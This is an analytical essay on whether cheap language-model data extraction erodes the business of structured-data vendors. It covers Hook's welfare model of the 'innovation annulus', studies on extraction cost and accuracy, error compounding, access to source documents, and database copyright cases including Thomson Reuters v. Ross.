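Hook pictures structured data as two circles, one inside the other. The inner circle holds data that anyone may use for free, such as titles and journal names. The outer circle marks the limit of what anyone has structured so far. Firms sell the data in the ring between them, which Hook calls the "innovation annulus". The ring would vanish if authors and publishers supplied perfectly structured data at publication, because nobody would need to clean it up afterwards. The ring is wider the further publishing falls short of this. Hook accepts that market power can also widen it, as it did when Web of Science and Scopus had few rivals.

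Of the three frictions that keep the ring open, language models most ease the variety in the sources, as they did with the heating descriptions in Aberdeen. A physicist's address may appear as "University of Oxford", "Oxford University" or "Dept. of Physics, Oxford", and thousands of journals format their references differently. Another friction is decay, since records go out of date and somebody has to pay for upkeep every year.

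The last friction is that people keep wanting new kinds of data. Twenty years ago nobody needed a structured record of how researchers had used AI in a paper. A growing number of journals now require authors to disclose it, but the disclosure may be in the methods section, in the acknowledgements or missing, and it has no standard wording. Author contributions do have a standard vocabulary, but as of 2024 only 22.5 per cent of research articles with full text in Dimensions, Digital Science's database, used it.

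Lists of research organisations were once sold and are now free. Digital Science built one in 2015 because no open list existed, and put it in the public domain in December 2016. It grew to more than 100,000 institutions. In 2021 the company stopped releasing it in favour of a community-run registry.

In 2024, Hook still expected the ring to close. Digital Science's *How the Barcelona Declaration promotes openness, transparency and innovation* set out an early version of the model and predicted that the two circles would meet within ten years. The 2026 paper calls the ring permanent, because it reopens around each new kind of data. But the earlier article also expected the company's effort to move on to checking where information came from and whether it could be trusted, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

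### How wide the ring should be

Hook also asks how wide the ring ought to be, using the approach that the economist William Nordhaus applied to patents. A longer patent gives inventors more reason to invest but keeps prices high for longer, and a wider ring involves a similar trade-off. For one kind of data, Hook writes the benefit to society as:

W = V(r_o) + B(r_i) − C(r_o) − M(r_i)

- W is total welfare, meaning all the benefits minus all the costs.
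- r_o is the radius of the outer circle, or how far anyone has structured the data. r_i is the radius of the inner circle, or how much of it is free. The width of the ring is w = r_o − r_i.
- V(r_o) is the value to all users of having the data structured that far, whether or not they pay. Each further step adds less.
- B(r_i) is the extra benefit of making the inner part free, for example to universities that could not afford a subscription. The first steps matter most.
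- C(r_o) is the cost of structuring the data and keeping it current. Each further step costs more.
- M(r_i) is the added cost of running the free part, including distribution, oversight and long-term preservation.

The system must also be able to pay for itself:

R(w) + S > C(r_o) + M(r_i)

Here R(w) is the revenue from selling data in the ring, and S is public subsidy. If the ring has no width, that revenue is zero, so subsidy would have to cover every cost.

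Hook draws five predictions from this. The best ring is wider where structuring costs more, as with linking drug patents to papers, and narrower where free access does the most good. It also narrows as technology cuts the cost of structuring. A subsidy can substitute for a wider ring. If the ring is too thin to pay for new structuring, open data also grows more slowly, because data has to be structured before anyone can give it away.

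The prediction about falling costs matters most for extraction, and the formulas do not guarantee it. When C falls, the system needs less revenue, so more data can be free and the inner circle grows. But cheaper structuring also makes it worthwhile to structure more data, so the outer circle grows too. An invented example shows both effects. Let V = 12r_o − r_o²/2, B = 6r_i − r_i²/2, C = r_o²/2, M = r_i²/2 and R = 6w, with no subsidy. The table gives the choices that maximize W, first at the original cost and then with C halved.

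| Situation | Free core (r_i) | Frontier (r_o) | Width of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Half the cost, frontier can move | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Half the cost, frontier stuck at 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Free data grows in both cases, but the ring narrows only when there is little left to structure. Hook's prediction therefore fits a paper's title or a company's annual revenue better than open-ended material such as the reasoning in a judgment. Hook also notes that AI companies' automated harvesting has made open services more expensive to run, which raises M.

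Hook's published rule for the best width also errs towards a wide ring. When revenue already covers the costs, the rule is B′(r_i) = M′(r_i) + R′(w), where the dash means the change from one more small step. This counts sellers' lost revenue as a loss to society. But W has no revenue term, because revenue only passes from buyers to sellers, so W is highest where B′(r_i) = M′(r_i). Under the correct rule, more data should be free.

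The warning about a ring that is too thin does not depend on this error. For example, the community registry of research organisations grew out of a list that a company had paid to compile. But customers don't have to fund such work, and the free index OpenAlex relied on philanthropy.

Hook acknowledges that nobody has estimated any of these functions for any kind of research data. He was chief executive of Digital Science when he wrote the paper, and he says in it that readers could take the framework as a defence of his employer's business model. Digital Science (2026) announced his move to its parent company, Holtzbrinck, from 1 August.

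### Harder refinement and new data

Hook expects that customers will no longer pay for structured data unless it is good enough to support an investment decision or a submission to a regulator. He compares this with finance, where customers still paid a premium for analysis after basic market data became cheap, and with satellite images, where people who could interpret the images were still in demand after the images became free. The paper gives no figures for either case.

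Hook also warns that errors can spread. If a university uses a model to fill in missing affiliations and adds the results to a shared database without saying how it got them, the next user takes them as fact and builds on them. Hook concludes that a central supplier that records each processing step is more reliable than many separate extractions. Digital Science would benefit from that conclusion, but Gun's experiment with company filings independently supports it, since the results depended heavily on the counting rules.

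Hook comes close to making the case for incumbents. He writes that AI works best on large, well-organised collections, so firms that already hold them gain disproportionately because they have training material and known answers to test against. The only source he cites for this is *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, which predates large language models. Flatiron's use of its checked patient records is better evidence, though it covers only one company.

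Entrants can also create new kinds of data. a16z's *The Incumbents Are Coming* describes how Harvey, the legal AI start-up, trained a model without customer data. Harvey made about 1,750 simulated legal assignments from synthetic, public and expert-written material, each with its own documents and tools. The assignments had about 50 grading criteria on average, or about 87,500 in all. At ten minutes per criterion, these would take one expert about seven years. That is expensive for a start-up, but far less work than the decades that went into a legal archive. A legal publisher could do the same with its own editors, so the method removes a disadvantage for entrants without giving them a lasting lead.

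### When daily work matters more than data

Some founders and investors think the lasting value lies outside the dataset. *In Defence of Vertical Software*, the essay by Hebbia's founder George Sivulka that contains the "last mile" argument, describes software as a stored process. The full version, published by a16z, gives examples of two teams in one investment firm that use different compliance flags, and two managing directors at one bank who want different summaries of the same kind of sale document. Perhaps 90 per cent of a team's method is routine, and Sivulka places the value in the other 10 per cent. Learning it means working with one team at a time, which he calls "process engineering". He believes that general model developers cannot do this because they build for everyone.

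Much of this advantage is still data. For example, Hebbia's knowledge of a credit team's preferences is usage data, which helps Hebbia keep that team as a customer but is much less useful for winning new ones.

In *Forget the data moat*, Artis Bisers, an investment manager at the venture capital firm Vendep, makes the argument more bluntly. He calls the advantage from proprietary data "fleeting" and advises software companies to handle something that customers cannot easily interrupt. A restaurant can change its scheduling app in an afternoon, but it cannot move its payments, payroll and banking over a weekend. Companies can get the same hold by directing physical goods or by keeping the records that prove a customer followed the rules, though only the record-keeping is a natural fit for a data vendor. Bisers objects to relying on a stock of old data, but he still sees value in a steady supply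 from current work. He expects AI companies to buy accounting or logistics firms and run them, and he counts the live, private data from those operations among their advantages.

In *Good news*, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), two investors at Andreessen Horowitz, assess the seven sources of lasting advantage listed by the business writer Hamilton Helmer. They think the strongest may be "process power", their term for Sivulka's idea. They expect brands to hold up, because managers still want a supplier that nobody will blame them for choosing, and they expect hard-to-get data to become more valuable. Of the seven, they expect only switching costs to weaken, since AI agents can do much of the work of moving to a new supplier.

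Those two judgments conflict. Process power protects a supplier because the customer's methods are hard to rebuild elsewhere, and that difficulty is itself a switching cost. If an agent can export a team's templates, approvals and past corrections, a rival can learn the team's methods much faster. For example, anyone with permission could copy Fintool's method files.

In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar give one reason customers may still stay with a supplier. They use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when a company's rules sit in prompts and agent instructions. A prompt that decides which claims go to a manager is an informal policy, and when the policy changes, somebody has to find, update and test every such prompt. A supplier that keeps the rules in one controlled system spares its customers that work.

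Hydari and Muzaffar's longer theory paper, *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), argues that such protection should last where an output is hard to check or one named party must answer for it. The supplier then keeps control of the evidence and the sign-off. Where an output is easy to check and responsibility for it can pass to someone else, the capability becomes a component that any AI agent can call, as is usually the case with extracting fields from documents. A vertical dataset can contain both kinds of output. A customer can check last year's revenue against the filing in a minute, but has to trust the vendor that a bankruptcy history is complete, because checking it would mean rebuilding it.

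This protection can also weaken. *Going Headless?* gives the example of reviewing documents for lawsuits, which lawyers once treated as professional judgment and now do largely with software. Customers may similarly come to accept statistical checks of a dataset.

### Why established firms may still come out ahead

Workflow, trust and customer relationships take years to build, so moving the advantage there does not by itself help newcomers. Thomson Reuters and S&P Global have customers who know their products, and banks have already approved them as suppliers. Grogan lists trust earned through years of reliable operation as a source of value alongside private data, and established firms often have both. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect control of such complementary assets to produce a concentrated market for general AI models. They see somewhat better prospects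 for newcomers that build applications on those models, as most challengers to data vendors do.

Data owners also earn money from the workflow companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) reports that financial data providers such as LSEG and PitchBook supply both the large AI developers and specialised start-ups, so they collect revenue whichever product banks choose. This counts against Bisers's claim that the data advantage is short-lived, though revenue alone does not show how much of the profit the data owners keep. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports doubts about whether the workflow companies can survive competition from Anthropic and OpenAI, and F-Prime Capital's *In Defense of Software. In Defense of Humans* admits that its earlier case for specialised software already "feels quaint", while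 still defending it.

Start-ups have more room to compete when a customer's work extends beyond the incumbent's records. a16z points out that a contract is only one part of a legal matter, which also involves other documents, several people and often another company's systems. An incumbent that stores the contracts can charge for access to them and offer its own AI agent, but it has data on only part of the work.

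Pricing gives entrants another opening. Immerman and Rodriguez contrast Zendesk, which charges for each customer service employee who uses its software, with the start-up Decagon, which charges for each conversation its AI handles. Zendesk cannot switch to charging per conversation without losing income from its existing customers. FactSet, which charges per user, has a similar problem. If one analyst with an AI agent can do the searches that ten analysts did before, a bank could cancel nine of its ten accounts. FactSet could charge for each search instead, but banks that still have ten analysts might then pay less too.

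## How cheap and how accurate extraction is now

All three positions assume that language models can extract data cheaply and accurately enough to build a product on. Several studies from 2026 report cost and accuracy, but their cost figures cover very different amounts of work, and most exclude the cost of having people prepare the documents and check the results.

### What extraction costs per document

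In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected concrete test results from research papers. Each record gives the recipe, the chemistry of the cement, how the sample hardened and how much pressure it withstood. These facts are often spread over several tables and paragraphs, so the team split the work into a chain of prompts. Some find the relevant tables and sentences, and others spell out abbreviations, convert units and combine the facts into one record.

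GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the final extraction. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and each paper took about 257,000 tokens of input and 52,000 of output. At December 2025 prices that came to $1.17 a paper, or $324 for all 278 papers. Experts took 21.6 minutes to extract the data from a paper by hand, which costs $7.20 at $20 an hour. The team tested the model against 58 papers extracted by hand, and GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.97, but the test accepted any number within 5 per cent of the right one. A revenue figure that was 4 per cent out would therefore pass, though it would be a serious error in Compustat.

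The $1.17 covers only extraction. Models first cut 27,830 papers down to 405, and people then removed another 127. At the speed the team measured, extracting data from the 58 test papers by hand would take about 21 hours and cost $418 at the same wage, more than model extraction cost for the whole collection. The team also checked records from more than 120 other papers. Its final dataset has 8,979 records, nearly twice as many as the largest earlier one, which its makers have not released. This supports the erosion argument, since four researchers used published papers to build a larger dataset than a private one. But they kept only papers with clear tables and standard units. Of the 2,387 papers on the right kinds of cement, nearly two-thirds had no table of strength results, and the pipeline cannot read charts. A vendor that promised complete coverage would have to handle those papers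 too.

Extraction gets much cheaper when the model does not have to read the whole document. In a set of similar documents, the answer to a question tends to be in a similar place, such as the income statement of a 10-K. *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2027) uses an AI agent to study a few sample documents and write small programs that find the likely passage. It then picks a cheap set of these programs that still works on the samples. For each new document, a small model checks whether the passage contains enough to answer the question. If it does, a stronger model answers from the passage. If not, Scout adds more passages.

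Across six collections, including court opinions and company filings, Scout averaged 89.8 per cent accuracy at $0.0047 a document. An agent that wrote and chose its own programs, without Scout's selection method, cost $0.016 a document and was right 73.9 per cent of the time. Giving an agent every document in full cost $0.32 and was no more accurate than Scout.

These prices are for one question per document. Lin and colleagues asked 12 to 16 questions about each collection, so a record with 13 fields would cost about six cents. More than half of Scout's cost was the one-off work of writing and choosing the programs. Applying them costs about $0.0016 per question for each document, so a vendor with a large collection would pay less than the average per question. The largest collection had 294 documents, and the paper's costs for 1,000 documents are mostly projections. For four of the six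 collections, two runs of another model supplied the answer key and people settled only the disagreements, so any mistake that both runs made counted as correct.

Shankar and colleagues save money by giving cheap models easier questions. For example, before an expensive model decides whether an opinion overturns a lower court, a cheap one checks whether the opinion mentions a lower court. Over eight tasks, this approach cost 86 per cent less than using the expensive model for everything. The aim was to match the expensive model's answers on 90 per cent of documents, a target that does not account for the expensive model's own errors.

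Business documents vary more in layout than court opinions do. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, such as fund reports, tax forms and invoices. The table shows F1 scores as percentages for six of the systems, with prices from July 2026.

| System | Cents per page | All documents | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
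| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 8.1 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 16.2 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 1.0 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 or less | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, run on the testers' own machines | no comparable price | 87.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 |

Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, which ranked first, but they have published the documents and scoring code, so rivals can check the result. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can write programs and reread a document, while Gemini and Qwen answered in a single step. On long documents, single-step models mostly stopped early and left out rows, and all of them scored below 10 per cent on tables of more than 1,000 rows.

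The annual reports in Moslonka and colleagues' collection had a median length of 124 pages. Extracting data from a report that long would cost about $10 with the most accurate system and $1.24 with LlamaExtract's cheapest tier. A fund would pay about $20,000 to process 2,000 of them with the most accurate system, still far less than the $150,000 that a team of ten pays FactSet each year. But the fund would get a separate set of fields for each report. Matching companies across documents and keeping their records current is much of what FactSet sells, and ExtractBench does not test whether a system can do either.

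### A million documents

The totals below multiply each study's cost per document by a million and add an assumed two minutes of human checking per document. None of the studies processed that many documents, although Lin and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5.5 read a million long financial reports in full would cost about $275,000.

| What the money buys | Per document | A million documents |
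|---|---|---|
| One field, at Scout's average price | $0.0047 | $4,700 |
| Thirteen fields, at the same price | $0.061 | $61,000 |
| Two minutes of checking at $20 an hour | $0.67 | $670,000 |
| One concrete paper, by model | $1.17 | $1.17 million |
| One concrete paper, by hand | $7.20 | $7.2 million |

The rows give prices for different jobs, since a concrete paper yields many records with over 100 attributes. But checking costs about 140 times as much as the cheapest extraction. Even with 13 fields, checking makes up more than 90 per cent of the total, so halving the price of the models again would save only about 4 per cent. For the concrete papers, extraction and checking together would cost $1.84 million, about a quarter of the cost by hand.

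Checking a model's answers may take longer than two minutes per patient. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) timed two residents, a fellow and a medical student filling in a research database from hospital notes. They took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient by hand and 3.6 minutes when correcting a model's answers. At 3.6 minutes each, checking a million patients' records would cost $1.2 million at $20 an hour, and several times more at a doctor's pay.

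A vendor can spend far less by checking a sample. Checking 1,000 random records would cost about $670 and could estimate an error rate near 2 per cent to within about one percentage point. That is enough for a customer who studies averages over many companies, but it doesn't correct errors in the other 999,000 records. The vendor could also have a second model review the first model's output and send only disputed records to people. If the models disagreed on a quarter of the records, checking would cost about $167,000. Mistakes that both models made would remain, and Zhang and colleagues warn that systems from the same family share mistakes.

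### Models and trained readers

Hospitals in the United States employ specialists, called abstractors, to answer hundreds of set questions about each heart patient for a national registry. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, compared Claude models with two abstractors on the records of 25 patients. The abstractors agreed on about 98 per cent of the questions and settled the rest by discussion. The models exactly matched the abstractors' final answers 87 per cent of the time.

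Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. The models averaged 96 per cent on whether a patient had received a drug or suffered a particular event, but 62 per cent on when events happened. They gave the right arrival time for only 20 per cent of patients, because the triage note, the ambulance record and the bill may all give different times. The 62 per cent is a rough figure because it comes from only four questions. The models also had an advantage in the comparison, since experienced abstractors had already chosen the documents they saw for each question. Newer models might do better, as the team used the older Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler questions. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, whose abstractors wrote the reference answers, and the other two advise the company.

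Flatiron's prostate cancer extraction came within about two points of its expert readers. Preparation probably explains part of the difference between this and the registry result. Flatiron based its instructions on ten years of experience with its own forms, while Matheson and colleagues gave the models the registry's definitions word for word. A newcomer starting from published definitions should expect accuracy closer to the registry result until it has refined its own instructions.

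Results can look much better on invented records. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* reports over 99 per cent accuracy on 40 synthetic patient letters, slightly above a human reader. Real patients have longer records. Those in Neuse and colleagues' test had a median of 279 notes each, and people got only 68 per cent of the entries right without the model, against 89 per cent with its help. Routine human entries can also be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a manual review found that about 7.5 per cent of the existing entries in a radiation oncology test set were inaccurate. An entrant can therefore match an established dataset without perfect records, but it needs to know how accurate that dataset is.

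Accuracy on one source may not carry over to another. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could find the service affected by each computing failure. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o found the right service in all of Amazon's reports and 61 per cent of Microsoft's. A vendor that adds documents from a new court or regulator therefore has to test its extraction again.

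### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each field right with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, it gets all n fields right with probability pⁿ. With 20 fields at 98 per cent accuracy, 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67, so about a third of the records contain at least one error. To get 95 per cent of these records entirely right, the model would need about 99.7 per cent accuracy on each field. At Scout's 89.8 per cent, only about a quarter of 13-field records would have no errors.

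In practice, errors are not fully independent. A bad scan can spoil many fields in one record, which leaves more of the other records clean for the same overall accuracy. At the same 98 per cent accuracy, the share of perfect 20-field records could be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent, depending on how the errors cluster. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction* (Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in reports on blood clots in the lungs, where fewer than 4 per cent of individual entries were discordant but only a little over 75 per cent of reports were in complete agreement.

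The harm from extraction errors depends on how many fields a customer uses together. If 2 per cent of values in each field are wrong, a customer who needs only revenue gets a wrong figure for 2 per cent of companies, however long the record is. A lender whose formula combines five fields would have at least one wrong input for almost 10 per cent of companies, if errors are independent.

### Errors that matter and how to find them

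Omissions are the hardest errors for a checker to notice. In a test before their timed study, Neuse and colleagues' model averaged about 92 per cent on nine of 12 items and found nothing for the other three, including family history of cancer. Their checking screen showed only the values that the model had found, so a person could correct a wrong value but could not see that one was missing. Omissions are the worst kind of error for a fund that depends on a complete bankruptcy history. Programs can catch some of them, for example by comparing the sum of the extracted rows with the total printed below the table.

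The model can also extract a real value but assign it to the wrong thing. In the concrete papers, it sometimes took the sample size from a different test. The abbreviation "FA" can mean fly ash or fine aggregate, and some papers don't define it. A similar error in a financial database would be putting a subsidiary's revenue in the parent company's row. A quick search for the number won't reveal the mistake, because the number is in the document and looks plausible.

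Invented values were rarer in Neuse and colleagues' test, at 1.2 per cent of possible entries. The risk is higher in dense forms, where Zhang and colleagues found that systems typically fill in fields left blank. Telling a model to leave out uncertain answers helps only a little. When Matheson and colleagues did so, the models declined only 4.9 per cent of the timing questions, even though they were wrong on these more than a third of the time.

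Arithmetic mistakes can be larger but easier to find. GPT-4o sometimes read a chemical dose of 0.5 per cent as 0.5, which made the result 100 times too big. Li and colleagues caught these errors by looking for extreme values.

To check a value quickly, a person needs to know where it came from. Neuse and colleagues had the model return a quotation and the note's number with each value, and their screen highlighted the passage. This is a large part of why checking was faster than reading the notes from the start. A program can also confirm that the quotation appears in the document, but not that it answers the question.

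Commercial systems often draw a box around the extracted value on the page. Zhang and colleagues gave credit only if the value was right and the box closely matched the correct one. The best system scored 46.4 per cent on this test and 84.9 per cent when it only had to name the right page. A slightly oversized box can fail the stricter test and still help a reader, so the lower score probably understates how useful the boxes are. The general models and coding agents returned no locations by default and scored zero. An entrant that uses them would have to build the location feature itself or have its checkers search each document for the value.

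### Who can do it, and what still costs money

The median price of a million input tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)*. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year.

The newest cheap model is not always the best choice for long documents. *From BERT to Frontier Agents (2026)* compares GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with GPT-5.5, which came out 11 weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna did better on seven of ten tests of professional and agent work, but scored 41.3 per cent on recalling details from long texts, against 81.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. With the same number of tokens, a concrete paper would cost about $0.57 with Luna and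 $2.86 with GPT-5.5, compared with $1.17 with GPT-4o.

A cheap model may be enough for simpler fields. When Chu and colleagues included examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94.1 per cent on Amazon's incident reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose input tokens cost 12 times as much, scored 94.8 per cent.

Open-weight models make extraction even more widely available, because anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Li and colleagues tested 17 models, seven of them open-weight, and all had F1 scores above 0.85. On ExtractBench's short documents, the open-weight Qwen3.6 did better than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Being able to run a model locally matters most where records cannot leave the building. Posta (2026) reports that local open-weight models reliably extracted data from complex pathology reports while the institution kept control of the records. Neuse and colleagues also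 used an open model on the hospital's own computers. A hospital can therefore structure its notes without handing them to a data vendor or an AI company. Since incumbents, entrants and customers can all use similar models, the ability to extract data gives none of them much advantage on its own.

Other steps remain expensive, even without counting licence fees for the documents. Someone has to decide exactly what each field means. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) points out that reviewing patient records requires case-by-case judgment, while models usually need precise instructions, and that running models over large collections still takes technical skill.

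Every new set of fields also needs an answer key. For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records (2025)*, reviewers built one by spending about 30 minutes on each of 100 patient charts, or 50 hours in all. That work takes the same time whether the finished dataset covers 1,000 patients or a million, so a firm that sells to many customers can bear the expense more easily than a hospital that needs the data once.

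## Who can obtain and lawfully use the source documents

These prices exclude the cost of obtaining the documents, which can be higher than the cost of extracting data from them. PACER, the US federal courts' online records system, charges 10 cents a page for most documents, up to $3 each. Downloading a million ten-page briefs and motions would cost $1 million, while extracting 13 fields from each at Scout's price would cost about $61,000. Free extraction would cut the total by less than 6 per cent.

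Some owners refuse to sell at all. Hook distinguishes the technical cost of structuring research data from the legal barriers to access because they need different remedies. Better tools and common standards reduce the technical cost, but opening paywalled articles requires licensing reform, collective agreements or new policy.

### Four kinds of source

| Source documents | Examples | Main obstacle | Effect of cheap extraction |
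|---|---|---|---|
| Public and downloadable | SEC filings, many appeal judgments | Almost none | Entrants can rebuild the records |
| Public but awkward to collect | County court files, building permits | Fees, scattered websites, paper | Reading gets much cheaper, collecting only somewhat |
| Licensed | Journal articles, exchange prices | Price and terms | Depends on the owner |
| Confidential | Patient notes, loan files, private contracts | Privacy law and duties of confidence | Mainly helps the holder |

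The SEC allows a program ten requests a second, so an entrant could download a million filings in little more than a day. County records are much slower to gather, because the United States has more than 3,000 counties and many run their own websites. Language models can write a collection program for each site and repair it when the site changes, but they cannot scan records that exist only on paper.

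Access to confidential documents depends on the holder's cooperation. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can share patient records without the patients' consent if it first removes the details that identify them. These details are hard to remove from doctors' notes because a name or a recognisable event can appear anywhere in the text. A language model can look for them, but the hospital has to run it or authorise someone else to do so.

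### Facts, investment and contracts

US copyright protects original expression but not facts. The Supreme Court applied this to databases in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published directories for a wider area. Feist copied about 1,300 of them, including four fake ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Court ruled for Feist because names and numbers are facts and an alphabetical list of them shows no creativity. The effort of gathering facts is not enough to earn protection. A compiler can hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement, but rivals may still copy the facts in it.

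Under copyright law, anyone may reuse a company's reported revenue, even if they found it in Compustat. Professional estimates can be protected. In *CCC v. Maclean Hunter* (1994), a federal appeals court protected the values in a used-car price guide because they expressed the editors' judgment. Compustat's adjusted profit for UPS falls between these cases, since analysts applied a rule to a reported number. An entrant can avoid the question by applying its own rule to the figures in the 10-K.

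The same appeals court supported that approach for judgments in *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998). HyperLaw, a small publisher, wanted to copy judgments from the printed volumes of West, the leading US law publisher. The court let it copy the text, including minor details that West's editors had added, as long as it left out West's summaries of the law.

Since 1996, European Union law has let a database maker who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents stop others from copying a substantial part of them for 15 years, even if every entry is a fact. Substantial new investment starts a new term. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this right in 2004, in a case the British Horseracing Board brought to stop the bookmaker William Hill from using its lists of races and runners. The court counted spending on gathering existing data but not on creating data, and the board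 had created the lists itself. A firm that extracts records from other people's documents is gathering existing data, so it has a better claim than the board had.

The EU database right covers only makers based in the EU, and it does not stop a rival from returning to the source documents. Cheap extraction might also weaken the right, because a firm that spent $5,000 on a model may not be able to show the substantial investment it requires, as a firm that spent years of analysts' wages easily can.

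A program has to copy a document to read it, and that copying may infringe copyright if the document is protected, as most journal articles are. US courts decide whether such copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the owner's market. In the EU, anyone with lawful access may copy works for text and data mining unless the owner opts out. Owners cannot opt out of mining by universities and similar bodies for scientific research, so a university may be able to mine articles that a start-up cannot.

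Contracts can restrict the use of data that copyright does not protect. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper, private-use version of ProCD's CD-ROM of telephone listings and resold the listings online. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the licence included in the box, although copyright probably did not protect the listings, just as it had not protected Rural's. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2015, when it allowed Ryanair to rely on its website's terms against a price-comparison site even if no copyright or database right covered the flight data. However, a contract binds only those who agree to it.

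### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The leading US case on the boundary between public documents and a vendor's additions is about Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained for the appeal court that Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment, each linked to the relevant passage. The editors generally follow the court's wording and try to stay under 800 characters, but each headnote must make sense to someone who has not read the judgment. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the judgments.

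The startup Ross set out to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judgments. It had about ten million judgments but needed examples of good answers to train its system. It hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross thus benefited from the Westlaw editors' wording and their work matching points of law to text, although its users saw only passages from judgments.

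Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely declined to decide the case without a trial, but he later changed his mind. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes his February 2025 decision as the first by a US court on whether fair use covers AI training data. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the judgments. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that Ross had copied 2,243 of them.

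On fair use, Bibas sided with Ross on two points, finding that the headnotes were not very creative and that Ross had not shown them to the public. But he gave more weight to Ross's commercial purpose and to the harm to Thomson Reuters' markets, including a possible market for AI training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called Ross's technology "decidedly niche", which is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to other AI systems.

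Ross appealed on whether the headnotes were original and whether its use was fair. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross argued at the June 2026 hearing that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400 headnotes, ten times the number in Bibas's finding, so Ross was probably counting all the headnotes behind the memos. Ross also conceded that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user.

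Its lawyers relied on an April 2026 decision by the same court about UpCodes, a website for looking up building codes. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges thought fair use probably covered the site's copying of privately written standards that the International Building Code incorporates. One weakness of the comparison is that, unlike headnotes, such standards may be legally binding on builders.

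On 29 September 2026 the appeal court ruled for Thomson Reuters on both questions. Originality takes only a little creativity, which the editors showed by choosing which point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase the note. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court calling Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", because training was only a step towards a competing search service. The court did not decide whether Westlaw's Key Number System, which sorts judgments by legal topic, is original, because Ross had not argued the point.

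Critics object that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because whoever owned the words would in effect own the idea. There may be few accurate ways to state a point of law in 800 characters. Several of Westlaw's newer competitors made this argument in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) makes the same criticism. The objection is strongest for headnotes that nearly repeat the court's words. However, Bibas counted only headnotes that differed clearly from the judgments, which suggests that other wordings were available.

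Ross then asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026. Ross's lawyers say the company will ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

### What an entrant can still do with judgments

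The ruling protects the editors' work from copying, but it does not prevent a firm from running a model over ten million of the same judgments and selling its own summaries. An entrant also has less need than Ross did for 25,000 worked examples, because a general model can already turn a point of law into a question and find the passage that answers it.

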